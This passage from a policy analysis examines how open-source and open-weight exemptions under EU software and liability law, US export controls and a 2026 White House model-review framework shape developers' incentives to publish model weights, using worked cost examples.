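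Researchers could also check whether open models cluster just below 10^25 FLOP of training compute more than closed models do, although the 30% margin that the Commission allows in compute estimates would blur the result. A court ruling may provide a better test. If judges decided that optional paid support counts as monetisation after all, some developers would lose the exemption while their costs, customers and competitors stayed the same. Researchers could then see whether those developers stopped publishing weights, stopped selling support, or wrote the required documents.

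None of the economic studies discussed so far makes any of these comparisons. Qiu and colleagues model what developers should do in theory, and Jamison and Yu estimate the value of openness from developers' choices but do not test how a change in the law affected those choices. A small effect would also be hard to find at the companies in this section, because each has far more at stake in a release than tens of thousands of euros. If the exemption has changed any decisions, it has more likely done so at a university or a small European firm that was already close to publishing.

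## European software rules that spare non-commercial open source

Two newer EU laws on ordinary software also make their open-source exemptions depend on monetisation. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and the new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. Both exempt authors who supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity, but any company that builds that software into a product and sells it is responsible under them.

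### How the exemption came about

The European Commission's September 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act excluded non-commercial open-source software, but only in a recital. The same recital treated charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity. Many open-source developers earn some money from support, while companies they have never dealt with build their code into products.

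The draft Cyber Resilience Act could have made open-source developers liable for security flaws in other companies' products, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. The draft also left unclear how the rules applied to developers working under a grant or sponsorship. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and other groups warned in an open letter that the law would have a chilling effect on open-source development.

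Negotiators reached a deal on the Cyber Resilience Act on 30 November 2023, as ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* reported. One critic of the draft added a note to an earlier post, *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, saying the new version appeared to have dealt with most of the problems.

Under the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), whether software counts as commercial depends on how someone supplies it, not on who paid for its development. Publishing free software is not a commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it. Contributors have no duties for a project they do not control. A non-profit organisation can earn money from its software without this counting as commercial activity if it spends everything left after costs on its non-profit aims.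 Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

### Lighter duties for stewards

Because so many commercial products depend on free code, lawmakers also created a category called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project going, without selling it. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* concludes that the definition is broad enough to include the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations. Individuals cannot be stewards, but a company can, for instance if it publishes and maintains a software library it wrote for its own products.

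The table compares a manufacturer's duties with those in the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024).

| Duty | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design, risk assessment and technical documentation | Yes | No |
| Fixing vulnerabilities | Yes, normally for at least five years | Must have a policy that encourages developers to do so |
| Reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting | Yes | Only if it helps to develop the software |
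| Reporting severe security incidents | Yes | Only if they affect development systems it provides |
| Cooperating with authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

A foundation that only organises events and manages a project's brand therefore does not have to report anything, but one that employs engineers on the project does. The rules are less clear for organisations that help only occasionally. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) lists this among the industry concerns that the Commission left unresolved.

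### When free software becomes commercial

The European Commission published draft guidance in March 2026 and a final version in July, neither of which binds the courts. The draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), applies the test to dozens of invented cases. The final version has the same main rules on donations, support and free editions, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

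The recitals suggest that accepting donations above a project's costs can be a commercial activity. The Commission is more lenient and does not treat a donation link as a sign that the developer intends to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. But a developer who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price.

Someone who publishes a free command-line tool can sell training and installation help without making the tool a commercial product, as long as people can use it without buying either. A paid edition that includes technical assistance is a commercial product, even if a free edition does the same things. Under the European Commission's draft, however, individuals can bundle support with access to the software if the price only covers their costs, including reasonable living expenses.

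A company can pay its employees to work on a project it does not control, or pay an outside developer to add a feature, without taking on duties for the project. Responsibility falls on the person or organisation that publishes the software and controls its releases, so permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible.

A company that sells software and also publishes a nearly identical free edition is the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. An individual in the same position has no duties for the free edition. But free software is still a commercial product if it is a way of selling something else, as when users can pay through a free privacy app for access to extra servers.

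### Maintainers who need an income

Like the AI Act's monetisation condition, a rule that exempts only non-commercial open source is hardest on people who need to earn a living from their software.

Suppose a manufacturer's duties take a quarter of one employee's time for five years at a two-person company. At the €9,000 a month assumed earlier, this costs €27,000 a year. A paid edition that brings in €40,000 a year would leave €13,000. If the company could instead earn €15,000 a year by selling optional support for a free edition, it would do better to drop the paid one. Its customers would then lose the only version that anyone had a legal duty to keep secure.

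The allowance for living expenses mostly helps individuals, so small companies are more exposed to the rules. European Union lawmakers gave small firms some relief based on size, including simpler documentation and no fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

The rules also give some projects a reason to reorganise as non-profits. In one of the Commission's examples, a browser maker earns money from deals with search engines but avoids a manufacturer's duties because it is a non-profit that spends its surplus on its mission. Non-profit status doesn't make the browser safer, but it is hard to call this regulatory arbitrage when lawmakers exempted non-profits on purpose.

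There is little evidence so far that projects have changed their funding or structure because of the Act, for example by ending paid support or becoming non-profits. Foundations have mostly prepared to comply. Seven of them joined to develop common standards, TechRadar reported, and a working group hosted by the Eclipse Foundation revised its advice for stewards after the draft guidance was published (Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper*). Projects may still change their funding or structure, since most duties are a year away.

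Public money could make the choice easier for some maintainers. An annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) refers to an Open Source Maintenance Instrument, which would support software on an EU list of critical dependencies.

### What a manufacturer owes for free code

A company that sells a home router containing a free library that a volunteer wrote must take reasonable care that the library does not make the router less secure. The company might check that the library receives regular updates, search a database of known flaws, or run its own tests.

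If the company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the library, it must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The company must also fix the router, tell the volunteer about the flaw and share any repair it has written, though the volunteer doesn't have to do anything.

The duty to share repairs reduces the free-riding that Lerner and Tirole described, because companies that profit from free code must give some work back. But every manufacturer that uses a library still has to check it. If 200 manufacturers each spend €5,000 on this, they spend €1 million in total. One thorough audit for €60,000 might serve them all at €300 each, but no company wants to pay for an audit that its competitors can use for free. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for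 free software, which manufacturers, users or public bodies can finance. These would make it easier to share the cost, though companies could still wait for someone else to pay.

### Liability for defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, but not for purely financial losses. Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet.

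The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company built a volunteer's open-source library into its router, and a flaw in the library caused the router to destroy a customer's family photographs, the company would be liable for any resulting financial loss and the volunteer would not.

If the library had come from a commercial supplier, the customer could claim compensation from either company. The router company could then try to recover its costs from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small firm that had negotiated a waiver. No contract can limit what either company owes the customer, so the disclaimers in most open-source licences would not protect a commercial publisher from such a claim.

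The two laws reinforce each other. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. A company that neglects its security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act may therefore also find it harder to defend against a compensation claim.

However, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Directive may define commercial activity differently. A recital in the Act states that supplying unmonetised free software is not a commercial activity. The Directive has no such statement, and its definition of commercial supply includes products that a business gives away. The Commission's guidance on the Act does not apply to other laws. A company that publishes free software to promote its cloud service might therefore be exempt from most duties under the Act but fully liable under the Directive. heise online's *Software providers beware*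 notes that the scope of the Directive's exemption is still under discussion.

### Whether model weights count as software

Neither law is clear about how to treat model weights. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and the Commission's draft guidance describes code as instructions. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so a file of weights alone probably falls outside the definition. The program that runs the model is software, and a commercial product containing both the program and the weights would have to be secure as a whole.

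If a court decided that weights are software, their developer would need the open-source exemption, which requires openly shared source code. For a model, "source code" could mean the weights themselves or the code and data used in training. Most open-weight models would fail the second, stricter test, and models with a user cap like Llama's would probably fail both. A company that published such weights for business reasons could then have a manufacturer's duties even if it charged nothing.

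The Cyber Resilience Act also gives developers little reason to publish weights instead of selling access. As Orrick explains, software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act's scope, so developers generally have no duties under it for a model that people use only through a website. The exception is a hosted model that the developer's own downloadable app cannot work without, since the law treats the two as one product. The Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance.

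The Product Liability Directive covers AI systems as software however people access them, so hosting a model does not take it outside the rules. But the Directive does not treat information as a product, and European Union lawmakers gave "mere source code" as an example. A file of weights might be information on a download site and part of a product once it runs inside a talking toy. If the toy gave dangerous advice and a child was hurt as a result, the toy maker could be liable. Whether the parents could also claim against the model's developer would depend on whether the weights counted as a product and whether the developer had supplied them commercially.

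The Directive's exclusion saves the Nordic-language firm in the earlier example at most €50,000, its entire expected liability. Adding the €42,000 saved under the AI Act brings the relief to at most €92,000, well short of the €250,000 needed to make publishing worthwhile.

### The case for placing duties on the final seller

An exemption can depend on a company's role in the supply chain as well as on how it earns money. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that legal duties should match what each actor knows and controls, and cites the Cyber Resilience Act along with age-verification laws that exempt open-source licences. A company that sells a router containing open-source code knows where the product will be used, earns money from it and can send updates to customers, while the volunteer who wrote the code may not even know the router exists.

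This approach also lets a company have different duties for different releases. A developer that publishes free weights and sells a chatbot built on them could have a manufacturer's duties for the chatbot and a steward's lighter duties for the weights, if the weights qualify as open-source software. It would not have to stop selling the chatbot to keep the lighter duties for the weights.

But the developer can still bear some of the cost through weaker demand. Suppose the toy maker can use a free model or pay €30,000 a year for a commercial one, and expects €40,000 a year in compensation claims either way. If it could recover half of those claims from the commercial supplier, the free model's advantage would shrink from €30,000 to €10,000 a year. Weaker demand matters to a developer such as Alibaba, whose cloud business benefits when companies adopt its models.

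If only the seller has duties, the original developer may also do less safety work, as happens in Laufer and colleagues' model of weak standards for adapters. A company that publishes a model to increase its cloud sales might respond this way, but an unpaid volunteer probably wouldn't, because they have no share of the revenue to protect.

Weights are harder to repair than code. A router company that uses an open-source library can read the source and rewrite a faulty line. A toy maker that uses an open model can test it, filter its answers or train it further, but cannot look through billions of numbers for the one that is wrong. The toy maker may need information about the training that only the original developer has, and the AI Act exempts developers of qualifying open models from the duty to provide it.

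Some harm involves no seller. For example, a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home puts no product on the market, so there is no manufacturer to check the model first. Sites that only host free software on open repositories don't count as suppliers under the Cyber Resilience Act either.

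## US export controls that do not reach published weights

The European exemptions spare developers paperwork, security duties or liability. American export law can exempt them from needing a government licence to supply foreign customers. This exemption covers any technology the owner has published, even if the owner earns money from it.

### Why publishing removes the licence

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the main rules under a 2018 statute. A company may need a licence from BIS before it sends an item on the control list abroad. It may also need one to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the US, because this counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's own country.

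These rules do not apply to published technology and software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. A book that anyone can buy qualifies, so the author can charge for it. Once something is public, a foreign government can get a copy as easily as anyone else, and a licence would achieve little. The exclusion also reflects the free-speech values of the First Amendment, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

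Whether an open-weight model counts as published under US export controls depends on its licence terms, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A licence that forbids commercial use disqualifies a model from the EU AI Act's exemption, but the model could still count as published in the United States if users may pass copies on. A model probably would not count as published there if its developer approved every download individually, even if downloads were free.

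### What changed for encryption software

For many years the US government did not extend this exclusion to encryption. It classed strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann over the spread of PGP, his email encryption program, as Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. The government closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

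US export controls treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence for a floppy disk of source code from the book. Three years later, the makers of PGP, an encryption program, exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

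The Commerce Department took over most controls on commercial encryption in 1996. In January 2000 it began letting people post encryption source code without a licence if they emailed the government the web address and charged no royalties on commercial products that others built with the code. The royalty ban was an early condition on monetisation, but a narrow one, since developers could still sell support or hardware.

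Several projects then published code they had held back or kept abroad:

- Netscape had removed the encryption parts when it released its browser's source code in 1998. They followed in 2000.
- Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, had kept encryption programs on a separate server outside the United States. It moved them into its main collection in 2002.
- The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, added general encryption functions in 2002. Until then, users had relied on a separate patch maintained abroad.

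This is better evidence than any available for the EU exemption, because these projects blamed the export rules for the missing code and changed course after the rules changed. But it comes from individual projects. The patent on RSA, a widely used encryption method, also expired in September 2000, which removed another obstacle.

The projects were also publishing the rest of their code. They had almost no sales to lose, so *S* in the decision rule was close to zero, and a licence for worldwide posting was nearly impossible to get. Exempting them from the licence requirement could therefore easily change what they published. A company that sells access to its best AI model has far more sales to lose.

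### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Operations used in fine-tuning counted toward the total.

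Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was one of 18 allied countries and territories. Under a broad exception, a company headquartered in the United States or one of those allies could hold the weights at its own sites anywhere outside Macau and a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, if it met security conditions.

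BIS chose to control weights because other parts of a model are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. A leak could be permanent, since the thief can copy the file and send it anywhere.

Published weights were exempt from the controls regardless of how much computing was used to train them. Models made by training published weights further were also exempt if the extra training stayed within a limit. BIS set that limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. National Law Review gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.

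To give a hospital in Brazil a copy of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, an American developer would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse. But the developer could have posted the weights online without a licence, making them available to the hospital and everyone else, including hostile governments.

BIS exempted published weights partly because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, had used a little over a third of that amount. BIS also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and it said publication helped small research groups studying safety and small firms such as makers of translation software. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

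Critics argued that the exclusion defeated the purpose of the rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* contends that it left most open-source AI development outside the controls. This was a minor problem while open models were weaker, but it would have grown as they caught up. BIS had warned that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all its capabilities. If the weights were published, such a group could download them.

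### How one open release frees several closed models

The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger one for free. In practice, a closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks.

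Suppose five companies have closed models, and the best open model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Another company then publishes a model that took 3 × 10^26. For simplicity, assume that every developer needs the same number of operations to reach a given capability.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 10^26 | Free to export | Free to export |
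| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free to export |
| C | 1.8 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free to export |
| D | 2.5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free to export |
| E | 6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

The open release raises the export control threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, so three closed models are no longer controlled. It also raises the limit on further training of published weights to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

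The step could be smaller in practice. BIS believed that leading closed developers got more capability from the same amount of computing. If those developers could match the new open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, BIS might have set the threshold there, and only model B would have escaped the controls. The rule did not make clear whose training methods counted in setting the threshold.

The publisher gets none of this relief. If the release saves the makers of B, C and D €10 million each, their combined gain is €30 million, and they owe the publisher nothing. The maker of D also cannot free its own best model by publishing an older one, because the published model would have to be at least as capable as D. It depends on another company to publish such a model. A Chinese open release could have had the same effect as an American one.

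### What the exclusion was worth

The AI Diffusion Rule put little pressure on American developers to publish model weights. It placed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs, so a company could keep selling foreign users access to a closed model on its own servers. It also let American and allied companies keep their foreign staff working on controlled models. The main business at risk was supplying copies of the weights to customers based outside the allied countries.

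If the frontier developer in the earlier example expected €20 million of its €500 million to come from such customers, publishing would have prevented at most €20 million in lost sales, compared with its €465 million shortfall from publishing.

The exclusion mattered more to some foreign companies because the rule also covered closed models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A developer in the Gulf that wanted to install such a model at customers' sites around the world would have needed licences that BIS intended to refuse. If it had no large API business to protect, publishing the weights would have been a reasonable way to avoid the licence requirement.

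Nobody had time to respond to the rule in this way. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". In August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, publicly opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

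### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality.

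The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Commerce first eased the order by letting named organisations and their foreign employees access Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, according to Cody.

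The directive reached activities that the AI Diffusion Rule had left alone.

| Activity | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Directive to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling hosted access to foreign users | No licence | Licence |
| Letting foreign employees of an American developer use the model | No licence | Licence |
| Sending a copy of closed weights abroad | Licence above 10^26 operations, with exceptions | Licence |
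| Downloading published weights | No licence | Not affected |

Commerce's legal authority for the directive was uncertain. The department could control a foreign user's access inside the United States only by treating that access as a "release" of technology, but a customer who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

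The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers another theory, that some individual answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would support controls on dangerous outputs more easily than a ban on all foreign use. One company sued on 23 June to challenge the directive.

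### Whether the directive made openness more attractive

The 12 June shutdown gave customers a strong reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it within hours, but the shutdown would not have affected a company running published weights on its own computers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers of a controlled hosted model may also need their own checks if foreign staff or automated systems can send it requests.

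Competitors quickly tried to benefit. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three models as responses to American policy. One is Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Another is an open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the directive. The third is Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana advertised as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

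This is probably true of the marketing but not of the models, since a large model takes more than a day or two to train and release. In its slogan, Sakana also promises freedom from American export controls, which a foreign company can offer without publishing anything.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the directive, and OpenRouter's customers like to switch models.

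*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the think tank CSIS, argues more broadly that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. If so, the directive raised *B*, the indirect gain from publishing, for companies already selling hosting and support around open models. Chinese companies were best placed to benefit.

The risk of a temporary shutdown barely changes the calculation for a closed American developer. Suppose the frontier developer earns its €500 million evenly over 500 days. An 18-day shutdown, the length Rasser (2026) gives in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would cost it €18 million. At a 10% chance of a shutdown, the expected loss is €1.8 million, or about 0.4% of the €465 million shortfall from publishing. Permanently losing customers would cost more, but probably not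 hundreds of millions.

### When escaping a licence is worth the lost revenue

A closed developer could in principle escape export licensing for good by publishing its weights. This would be a particularly clear case of regulatory arbitrage, because publication removes the licence requirement while giving even more access to the people the requirement was meant to exclude.

Publishing weights to escape an export directive is also very expensive. Suppose a permanent directive cuts off the frontier developer's foreign users, who provide half its revenue. *S* falls from €500 million to €250 million, and publishing would still leave the developer €215 million worse off, so it keeps its weights private and sells to Americans. If it can't tell foreign users from American ones and has to shut down completely, *S* falls to zero and publishing leaves it €35 million better off. Publishing pays only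 if the directive leaves the developer with less than €35 million in sales, or 7% of its original revenue.

Suppose a smaller developer expects €30 million from selling access, €25 million of it from abroad. Publishing the weights would instead bring €15 million in indirect gains and cost €5 million in preparation and expected liability, a net gain of €10 million. With no directive, the developer would be €20 million worse off publishing than staying closed. A permanent ban on foreign access would cut its expected sales to €5 million, so publishing would leave it €5 million better off.

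But a government is much less likely to send such an order to the smaller developer. A directive aimed at dangerous capabilities will usually apply to the strongest models, whose developers have the most revenue to lose by publishing the weights.

Publishing weights to avoid export controls makes most sense for organizations with few model sales to lose: chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud companies, universities, and developers whose older models hardly sell any more. Most of them already had other good reasons to publish.

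A developer whose model has just alarmed the government might not be able to escape export controls by publishing the weights. The rules apply until the weights are published, so BIS could try to block the release. No court has ruled on whether it can block the release of an AI model's weights. The government could also amend its rules to control weights after publication, as it once did with encryption source code. A developer that published a model the government had called dangerous would probably also face a much higher *L*, its expected liability for what others do with the model.

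### Controls at other points

Lawmakers who want to control open models have to look beyond publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Export controls could target the computing power needed to run a model. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs dozens of specialised chips to run it, so controls on selling or renting those chips can limit who uses it. This works poorly for a model like Muse Glimmer, which runs on one consumer graphics card. Efficient small models would become harder to control as they improved.

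Regulation could also target the companies that provide access to models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for dropping export controls that fail and relying on these companies instead, because they are often better placed to deal with misuse. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, likewise emphasises cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. A cloud company can check a customer's identity and cut off an account whether the model it hosts is open or closed. Duties on hosts would therefore give developers less reason to publish weights than duties on closed models alone, though they would not affect someone who runs a small model at home.

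The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. According to Rozenshtein, the House considered the Act necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software hosted in the United States. The Act would settle much of the argument about hosted models in the government's favour. If published weights stayed outside the rules, that exclusion would become more valuable, because closed developers would face a licensing risk that open ones did not.

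The most direct way to extend export controls to published weights is to require a license to publish them. A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Another warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send users to Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models too, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The article opposes a ban but also rejects a full exemption, arguing that open developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

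### Whether a licence to publish would violate free speech

A law that requires government permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing scheme and held that such a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and carry the burden of proof.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, used this argument against the export rules. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, finding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system lacked these safeguards. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First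 Amendment protects source code.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because an automated process produces them and nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. The panel in Bernstein's case said it was not ruling on all software. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend controls on weights in the same way.

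Requiring a license to publish weights might still restrict scientific communication, even if people can't understand the weights by reading them. Researchers examine weights to learn how models work, and publishing them lets others check and repeat results. A developer's many choices about data and training also shape a model's answers.

Ben Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that lawmakers should not wait for courts to decide whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. If such a system followed *Freedman*, officials would have to decide within a short deadline and defend a refusal before a judge. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, took effect the same evening and gave no details of the security concern. A government could still stop a dangerous release under the stricter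 procedure, but it would need evidence ready before the developer posted the weights.

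## The White House testing framework that leaves out open models

Ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The testing framework that followed in August reportedly leaves out open models, so a developer that publishes its weights avoids a possible delay of a month or more. Press reports don't mention any monetisation condition on this exemption.

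### What the order asks for

The 2 June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer that follows the whole sequence may wait longer than 30 days to reach ordinary customers.

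The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model. It doesn't mention open weights or whether a developer charges for its model.

Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. That draft gave the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, secured the 30-day window and a voluntary scheme over others who wanted a mandatory one.

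### What the press reported about the framework

The White House presented the finished framework to staff from leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to their accounts in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It also states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them. During a review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

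Reporters disagreed about whose open models are exempt. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) described an exemption for models made by American companies. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used the same wording in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, Politico, 2026) described an exemption for open models in general. The consultancy SmarterX cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models also appear to be exempt.

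The difference hardly matters to Moonshot or Alibaba, which were unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. It could matter to an American company that trains a Chinese open model further and publishes the result, because officials would have to decide whose model it was.

The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

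This secrecy weakens the exemption as an incentive. The threshold for coverage is also classified, and Stan notes that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A company deciding in August whether to publish a model the following spring could not read the exemption's terms or rely on them staying the same.

### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose again that the frontier developer would earn its €500 million from paid access evenly over 500 days. If a rival's next model will end those sales on a fixed date, a 30-day review costs the developer €30 million. If the review instead moves the whole sales period back by a month, the developer loses only the interest on its revenue, about €4 million at 10% a year. The delay is shorter if the developer runs its own final tests during the government's review. But according to Axios, officials asked for models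 as close to public release as possible, which limits how early a review can start.

Even at €30 million, the relief would be worth about 700 times the €42,000 that a small developer might save in paperwork under the EU AI Act. But it would cover only about 6% of the frontier developer's €465 million shortfall from publishing. The 90 days in the May draft would have covered 19%. Delay alone would make publishing worthwhile only if the government held up the closed model for 465 of its 500 days on the market.

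The only delay with public dates was shorter. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The delay lasted 12 days, though the government had seen the model before the limited launch.

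A developer can also refuse a voluntary review, so the exemption helps only to the extent that refusing would hurt the developer. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose afterwards. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme licensing in all but name, because the export directive showed companies what might happen if they did not cooperate. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that the company had been working with officials on the launch since before the directive.

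Suppose skipping the review adds a 10% chance of an order that costs the frontier developer €400 million in sales. The expected loss is €40 million, so the developer should accept a review that costs €30 million. If the added chance is 5%, the expected loss is €20 million. The developer should then skip the review, and the exemption is worth at most €20 million to the developer.

### Three companies

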